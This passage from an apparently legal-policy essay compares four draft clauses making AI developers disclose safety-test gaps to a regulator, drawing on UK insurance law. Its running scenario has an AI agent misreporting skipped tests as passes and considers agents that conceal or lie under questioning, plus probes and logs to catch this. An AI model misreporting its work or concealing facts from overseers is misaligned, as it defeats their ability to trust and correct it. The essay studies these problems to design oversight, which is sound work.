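> A developer must disclose every fact covered by Clause 1. It must also disclose every material fact that the listed search would have revealed, whether or not it carried out that search.

The regulator would publish the list in advance. A short one might read:

- Keep a log of every safety test, and the agent's full input, reasoning and activations, for five years. Report any test without a log as not completed.
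- Count the completed tests in the logs and compare the total with the agent's report.
- Ask the agent ten set questions about missing tests, in ordinary form and with prefilled answers.
- Run a probe that catches at least 80% of planted omissions and wrongly flags no more than 1% of complete runs. Repeat the tests behind every flag.
- The regulator will revise this list every year. Revisions will not apply to searches that developers have already made.

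In version A, the developer is in breach because counting the completed tests would have revealed the gap. Anyone can repeat the count to prove this, and it does not matter what any person or agent knew. The developer is also in breach in version B. No log shows that the twelve tests ran, so the developer should have reported them as not completed. In this case, a record-keeping rule that is easy to follow is more useful than the probe.

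The probe becomes useful when the logs are wrong, for instance if the software writes "completed" next to a test that never started. A probe that only just meets the minimum would miss one in five omissions, and the developer would not be in breach for missing those if the rest of the search also missed them. The minimum must also allow for chance, so a developer would have to catch 87 out of 100 planted omissions to show with 95% confidence that its probe catches at least 80%.

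The word "would" also settles, for this clause, the question that the Court of Appeal left open in *Delos*. If the agent lies in reply to the ten questions, the developer is not responsible for what an honest agent would have said. But neither counting the logs nor using the probe depends on the agent answering honestly. The regulator should still require developers to test the probe on models that conceal information, since it might perform much worse on them. If a developer has destroyed the records, so that nobody can repeat the search, the law could presume that the search would have revealed the fact.

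The main advantage of Clause 3 is certainty, because the developer knows what it must do and can budget for it. The developer also gains nothing by refusing to look, since it is responsible for the results either way. The regulator can raise the minimums as tools improve.

Nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to detect countries diverting nuclear material to weapons, provide a precedent for such numbers. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended numerical goals in 1977 for the quantity of material that mattered, the time allowed to detect its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The advisers described the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. An AI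 regulator might sensibly start with provisional guidelines too, since there may be no probe that reaches 80% on faults that nobody planted.

The list will always leave out faults nobody has thought of, and a developer that has completed it has little legal reason to search further. Developers may also train their agents to handle the ten questions well without making the agents more honest about anything else.

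### Clause 4: what a careful speaker would have said

> A developer must not make a false material statement to the regulator, or pass on one from an AI system, if a careful speaker with the information reasonably available would have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false.

This clause has no knowledge condition, so it does not matter what the system believed. It follows the proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. An evaluator first decides how likely the statement is to be false, using all the evidence, including anything found later. The evaluator then asks whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time, using information that it could easily get or that its developer should have given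 it.

A tribunal could make the second judgement by comparing the statement with what other AI systems say in the same situation. In the test-log case, it could run the faulty configuration file again, give 20 comparable agents the material the original agent had, and ask each for a report. The original statement was negligent if 18 of them report 388 results or say they are unsure, and probably not negligent if 18 report 400 passes.

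In version A, the agents would also have the log, so the developer would almost certainly be in breach. In version B, the outcome depends on whether the other clues would have alerted the agents. The tribunal would need a good reconstruction of the original agent's input, but not its activations.

This comparison fails if all the agents share the same fault, perhaps because their developers all rewarded clean test reports. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but this would be expensive. Alternatively, the evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems could each score the statement for accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement would be negligent only if both scores fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a claim that the evaluators scored at 0.02 would be negligent if the benchmark systems gave it 0.1, but not if they gave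 it 0.6.

Evans and colleagues do not want the standard to depend on how capable the system is, because companies could then escape responsibility by using weak systems. O'Keefe considers an objective test that does depend on capability, based on a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities as the agent. If the agent was too weak to notice the skipped tests, the developer could be in breach under the first approach but not the second. The first seems better for a disclosure duty because the developer chose the agent.

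Ayres and Balkin make much of the case for an objective standard. They argue that AI programs have no liberty to protect, and that the law cannot deter them from speaking as it can deter people. They would therefore hold the people and companies behind AI systems to standards such as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, similarly argues that negligence law works well for large general-purpose models because it is general and flexible. But Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that defames someone to a defective product, not to a careless journalist. On that view, a tribunal would examine how carefully the developer designed and tested the agent, and might excuse one false report from a well-designed one.

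It is also unclear how much care a careful speaker must take. Participants in the Institute for Law & AI workshop discussed whether human conduct sets too low a standard for AI. Under one proposal, an AI system would be unreasonable if it caused injury at a higher rate than humans and AI systems combined in the same activity. The *Proceedings* also mention a study in which both human jurors and language models gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Human or AI evaluators might therefore excuse this developer too easily if few developers compare reports with logs.

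The main weakness of Clause 4 is that it lets a developer omit information. If the developer had written "388 tests passed" and left out the other twelve, its statement would still have been true. Evans and colleagues accept this because they would almost never require an AI system to reveal particular information. To work as a disclosure duty, Clause 4 therefore needs a form with specific questions, such as "How many required tests did not finish?"

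Follow-up questions would also help with a model that conceals information. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the model whether a knowledgeable third party would think it had been misleading. The model then has to disclose the problem, refuse to answer (which is suspicious), or make another false statement that an evaluator can judge.

Developers might respond by adding caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues would allow suitably uncertain statements and expect users to prefer systems that don't hedge too much. Unlike these users, a regulator cannot switch to a different developer's safety statement, so the regulator's form should ask for a number and an explanation of any uncertainty.

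### The clauses side by side

The table assumes that no named person suspected the gap.

| | Clause 1: named people | Clause 2: registered facts | Clause 3: listed search | Clause 4: careful speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the developer in breach in version A? | No | Only with proof that the agent registered the gap | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Is it in breach in version B? | No | Only with the same proof | Yes, because of the missing logs | Depends on the clues in the agent's input |
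| What the regulator must prove | A person's knowledge or suspicion | What the agent registered | What the search would have revealed | That the statement was false and careless |
| Best evidence | Emails and testimony | Reasoning, behaviour and activations together | A repeat of the search | Reports from comparable agents |
| Omissions it misses | Anything only an agent registered | Anything nobody can prove the agent registered | Faults outside the list | Facts the developer never mentions |
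| Risk of false accusations | Low | High if tribunals trust probes too much | Low if the list is clear | Moderate, because of hindsight |
| Likely bad incentive | Read less | Delete activations | Search only what is listed | Say less and add caveats |
| A model that conceals when asked | Protects the developer | No defence, but harder to prove | Defeats the questions but not the log count | A false answer can be another breach |

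### Matching the penalty to the breach

A strict clause is easier to accept if an innocent breach has milder consequences for the developer than a deliberate one. Section 8 of the *Insurance Act 2015* separates deliberate or reckless breaches from all others, and the insurer has to prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless. If it does, Schedule 1 allows it to cancel the policy from the start, refuse every claim and keep the premium.

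For any other breach, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done after a fair presentation:

- If it would have refused the contract, it may cancel the policy and refuse all claims, but must return the premium.
- If it would have set different terms, it may apply those terms to the claim.
- If it would have charged more, it may reduce the claim in proportion to the premium it received.

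The formula for the last of these is:

share of the claim payable = premium charged ÷ higher premium × 100%

Suppose a business paid a premium of £60,000, but the insurer would have charged £100,000 if it had known everything. The business paid 60% of the higher premium, so the insurer can reduce a claim of £1,000,000 to £600,000. If the insurer would also have made the business bear the first £50,000 of any loss, it can apply that term too and pay 60% of £950,000, or £570,000.

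Airmic has given its members a sample clause that lets the insured pay the extra premium instead of having its claim reduced. In this example, the business would pay £40,000 and avoid losing £400,000 of its claim. The clause replaces only this reduction, which applies to breaches that are neither deliberate nor reckless, so a dishonest business could still lose its whole policy.

The insured might also argue that the breach made no difference because it would have met any condition the insurer imposed. The trial judge in *Delos* accepted this argument, finding that the insurers would have required the owners to replace Bairactaris as a director and that the owners would have done so. The Court of Appeal did not have to decide the point, but the insurers' reply persuaded Lord Justice Males. He reasoned that Schedule 1 changes the contract's terms in hindsight but does not change what the insured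 did. Otherwise, a business whose van was stolen from an unsafe street could argue that it would have parked somewhere safer if the insurer had told it to.

If a legislature grades the remedies, it can combine the four clauses. It could use Clause 3 or Clause 4 to decide whether there was a breach, and Clause 1 to decide whether the breach was deliberate. In version A, an honest developer would then have to correct its statement and run the twelve tests. If the head of safety had told staff not to open the log, the developer could face a large fine. A legislature that adopted Clause 2 should specify that an agent's knowledge can establish a breach but cannot make it deliberate. A developer deceived by its own agent would then have to fix the problem but would not be treated as dishonest.

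### What could replace the premium

A safety regulator does not charge premiums, but it can still ask what it would have done with the missing information. If it would have refused the release, it could order the developer to withdraw the model. If it would have set conditions, it could impose them now, for example by limiting the number of users until an outside tester has run the twelve tests.

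The remedy could be financial if developers had to deposit funds against possible harm. Suppose a developer deposited £60 million after reporting 400 passes, and the regulator would have required £100 million had it known about the gap. An honest developer could add the missing £40 million. Paying only 60% of each claim, as in insurance, would be wrong because the people harmed did not breach the duty.

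The developer may argue that it would have run the twelve tests if the regulator had asked, and that the model would have passed. On Males's reasoning, this would not excuse the breach. But a regulator can have the tests run afterwards, whereas nobody can find out whether a thief would have taken a van from a safer street. A pass would be a good reason for a smaller penalty. Evans and colleagues also think that penalties should rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, so wrongly reporting twelve minor tests should carry a much smaller penalty than wrongly reporting a test for help with biological weapons.

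An international agreement would need other remedies, because one government cannot easily fine another. A breach might lead to more inspections, loss of access to shared technical information or, in a serious case, the other side suspending its own promises.

Governments would also have unequal access to the models. The developer's home government might be able to examine the model's activations, while a foreign government might see only the safety statement. Under Clause 1, the foreign government would have to prove what the developer's staff knew. Clause 2 would be even harder for it to use, since the other side would hold nearly all the evidence. The foreign government could use Clause 4 without access to the model if it had the agent's input and suitable agents of its own, but the two governments might not agree on whose evaluators to trust.

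Clause 3 is the easiest to adapt because governments can negotiate the list beforehand, perhaps with numerical goals like those for nuclear safeguards. The list could let inspectors choose the test runs and receive only the probe's scores, not the weights. If a government refused even this, the agreement could presume that the search would have revealed the disputed fact. Since the government might be refusing only to protect secrets, the first consequence should be further inspection, not a finding that the breach was deliberate.
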